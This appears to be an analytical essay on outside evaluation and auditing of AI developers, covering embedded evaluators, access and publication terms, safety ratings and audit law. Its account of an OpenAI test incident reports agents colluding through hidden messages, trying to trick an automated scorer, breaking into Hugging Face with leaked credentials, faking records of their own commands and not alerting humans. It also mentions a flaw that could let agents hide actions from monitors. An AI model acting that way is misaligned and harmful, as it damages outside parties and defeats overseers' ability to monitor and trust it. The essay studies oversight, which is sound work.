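When Anthropic announced in October 2026 that METR staff were working inside the company, it listed four things an outside evaluator needs: expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). The list leaves out someone who can make the company act on the findings. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank regulators, unlike METR, can also order a bank to fix the problems their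 examiners find.

Outside evaluators need access to more than the finished product. They also need enough skill to find problems and question the company's explanations. They must be able to publish, or their findings stay with the managers, and someone must be able to penalize the company, or its managers can ignore even a damning public report. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, all four would be met only 41% of the time.

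Outsiders sometimes discover a problem without being given any access. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on an old German-language wiki. The agents shared answers to a task and ways around their restrictions. The people who found the posts could read every surviving message but not the agents' private reasoning, so they could only guess at the agents' motives.

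Companies have given evaluators more access over time. METR's first work with OpenAI and Anthropic consisted of informal pilots, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, and its test of GPT-4 did not cover the final version. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, but approved which non-public information METR could disclose. But Gomez and colleagues noted in December 2025 that outside checks mostly missed the risks from models that companies were using internally before release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked another company.

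### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking so that the test would show the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible.

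The agents installed software from a shared server. On July 8, 2026, some began leaving messages there in the names of folders they created. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

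The agents thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how the scorer worked, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognized that it was outside their task, but none tried to alert a human. The agents used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and download four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI first detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed a breach.

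### What the investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. They spent six days on its premises. OpenAI set the period they could study, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents, including what they did, why, and whether they hid it. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible to its own researchers as well.

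OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more. The investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and realized that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI later estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of it. The investigators noted this gap in their draft, and OpenAI then invited them back and provided a much larger set, covering a little over 90%. OpenAI may have wanted a more complete investigation for its own purposes, but an evaluator who can publish the limits of a study has some leverage to get more data. The larger set mattered because it showed that agents had faked the records of some of their own commands.

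Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators could not read everything they received. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. Wijk called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but doubted they would have noticed if it had. Greenblatt expects such investigations to get harder as models become more capable of sabotaging them (Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026)).

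OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also say they worried that a report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but a company has some influence over an investigation if it can refuse future ones.

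METR had earlier called for independent researchers to lead or thoroughly review such investigations, and to be able to run the models and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's terms allowed neither kind of access. One reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that companies should offer the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and that legislators should consider requiring this after severe incidents.

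### What OpenAI changed

Because METR's agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the main public evidence about the company's oversight comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That system uses automated monitors to read models' reasoning during training and testing, where OpenAI had previously done less monitoring. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also restricted the network connections available to high-risk tests and is building a way to quickly stop any test across the company.

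OpenAI would probably have made most of these changes without METR, since it had just allowed a public disaster. A separate review gives stronger evidence that outsiders improved its safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood examined the monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it patched those affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, with redactions that the evaluators could not individually disclose.

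The pilot worked because OpenAI wanted to find the vulnerabilities. The evaluators would have had much less power over a problem that OpenAI preferred to leave alone. They could still have helped by sending the full report to the Safety and Security Committee, which can order changes.

### The access terms of late 2026

In November 2026, two months after Altman promised employee-like access, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo tests models for deception, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies models' inner workings. Apollo has published the most detailed terms of the four.

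| | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people with company laptops and desks | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Seven agreed questions | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Contact with staff | Nine researchers interviewed | Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague | Approved staff only, though Apollo can suggest others |
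| Main limits on access | No study of safeguards or repairs | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavorable |

Anthropic's terms for METR are clearly better. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic gives most other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological weapons risks, needs the company's permission to publish.

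At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. Delays matter most when the finding concerns a model about to be released.

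thezvi thinks the four organizations are good choices but that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). So far, Altman has kept only part of the promise. Companies do have a real reason for caution, since evaluators who work with several developers could carry secrets between them. Anthropic deals with this partly by barring METR's other researchers from seeing the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

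Even good terms can leave readers with little evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). Details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive, but evaluators need them to judge how quickly the risks are growing. Even a few narrow categories of redaction can therefore cover most of the useful evidence.

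The report was still valuable because it corrected an impression Anthropic had given. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator without access to the private version could not have made that comparison.

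### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

METR takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. During the six days at OpenAI, the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits, which is more than a specialist costs for a year at Forethought's rate. Credits for a single investigation don't pay anyone's salary, so they create less of a conflict of interest than a fee would. Goodfire, by contrast, is partly a supplier to OpenAI, because it does its work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

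METR seems to have enough money. It said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A team of six costs about $1.9 million a year at Forethought's rate, so teams at five leading developers would cost about $9.5 million a year. METR's new commitments could pay for them for more than seven years. The harder problems are finding enough qualified people and persuading companies to let them in.

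Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable. Donors could offer to pay for the additional evaluators, which would remove cost as a reason to refuse.

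Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangements. Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The agreement makes it more awkward to stop evaluations completely, but a company could probably still replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. Evaluators would be more secure if companies appointed them for fixed terms of several years and had to publish the reasons for ending a term early. Campaigners could ask for both measures without asking companies to reveal secrets.

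### How ratings work

Raters need no permission, because they mostly work from published documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a developer identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the raters gave a percentage score, quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement. If each combination took an hour, the scoring would cost about $124,000 at Forethought's rate.

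Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which draws on practices in aviation and nuclear power. The raters work at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose staff also helped write the benchmark, so a company could score badly because it manages risk differently than SaferAI would.

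On the governance criteria, OpenAI and Naver scored 90% for board oversight, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored highest for having an executive responsible for risk, at 75%, while the median was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, publishes a broader *AI Safety Index*. A panel of experts grades companies in six areas, including current harms, governance, and plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The summer 2025 edition used 33 indicators. Companies can supplement the public evidence by answering a survey. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early and near-final versions of its o3 model. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade in the December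 2025 edition, a C+.

SaferAI's score helps a company's staff find missing clauses in one document, while the institute's grade lets journalists and job applicants quickly compare companies.

### Whether a score changes a company

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. AI developers compete for researchers, so a bad grade could make hiring harder. But no leading developer appears to have publicly credited a rating with changing its conduct. Frameworks have become longer and more detailed since 2023, but new laws, competitors' examples and the companies' own experience could explain that. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened.

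A company can raise its score more easily by rewriting a document than by changing its behavior. OpenAI's 90% for board oversight measured the commitments in its framework. Seven months later, its staff misjudged several warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and the board's safety committee may not have heard about them. The score may have been accurate, since the committee does have unusual powers, but it was a poor guide to how the company would handle an emergency.

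Publishing several documents adds to the problem. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, says the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on models it uses internally (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A rater who scores only the stronger voluntary policy could give the company credit for promises that regulators can't enforce. Raters should therefore score the two documents separately.

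California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework. Fines like this and investors' lawsuits both encourage companies to word their promises vaguely. A rating that rewards firm promises counters this incentive, but a few percentage points on a nonprofit's scale may not matter much to a company that fears a lawsuit.

Raters could make their scores harder to game by keeping a few criteria secret until after a company revises its framework. If the company improves only on the published criteria, it probably made the revisions to raise its score. Raters could also give points for evidence of what a company does in practice, such as the date of its last emergency drill or an outside evaluator's statement that the safety team had enough staff. To find out whether ratings change what companies do, raters could record a company's planned revisions before publishing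 its score and compare them with what it does a year later.

### From invitation to obligation

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly audits two years earlier, from 2026. Because the largest developers sell their products nationwide, one state's requirement can influence the whole industry.

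A legal duty to be audited prevents companies from refusing outside auditors, but it doesn't guarantee a useful audit. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily. If developers can choose among many competing auditors, they may choose the least demanding. Illinois officials will also need people who can tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

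Yearly audits are also too infrequent to keep up with model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major releases, so a yearly audit would happen only once every three releases. Annual audits are better suited to matters that change more slowly, such as whether warnings reach the board, while evaluators who work inside the company can follow each model. Outside lawyers and safety researchers have about a year before the audits begin, which they could use to draft a standard that covers internal testing and to train people to apply it.

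### What financial auditing got right and wrong

Financial auditors have dealt with many of the same problems for much longer. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts and inflating profits. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made the board's audit committee responsible for hiring them, and created a public body to inspect their work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, evaluates Anthropic's models. A similar ban on selling other services would stop a firm in Accenture's position from also selling consulting to Anthropic.

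US companies still pay their financial auditors, but an experiment in India suggests that auditors report more truthfully when someone else pays them. Factories in the state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois or another state could charge AI developers a fee and assign the auditors itself. Rechecking the results would be harder, because experts can more easily disagree about an AI model's risks than about how much a factory pollutes.

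Financial auditors also risk paying damages. If the accounts in an offering document are seriously wrong, investors can sue the auditor that approved them, and the auditor must show that it investigated reasonably to avoid liability. AI evaluators face little such pressure to be thorough. But full liability for a catastrophe would bankrupt any nonprofit, so the most careful evaluators might refuse the work. A law could instead make AI evaluators liable for gross negligence up to a fixed amount, and protect them from lawsuits by companies that dislike an honest report.

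AI audits differ from financial audits most in their standards. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed rules and with bank statements. AI auditors have no agreed rules for how safe a model must be, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. They can still verify simpler facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it described, who saw the results, and whether anyone overruled the safety team. Accountants also keep working papers that an inspector can review later. If AI auditors did the same, a second evaluator with clearance could check the evidence behind a redacted report.
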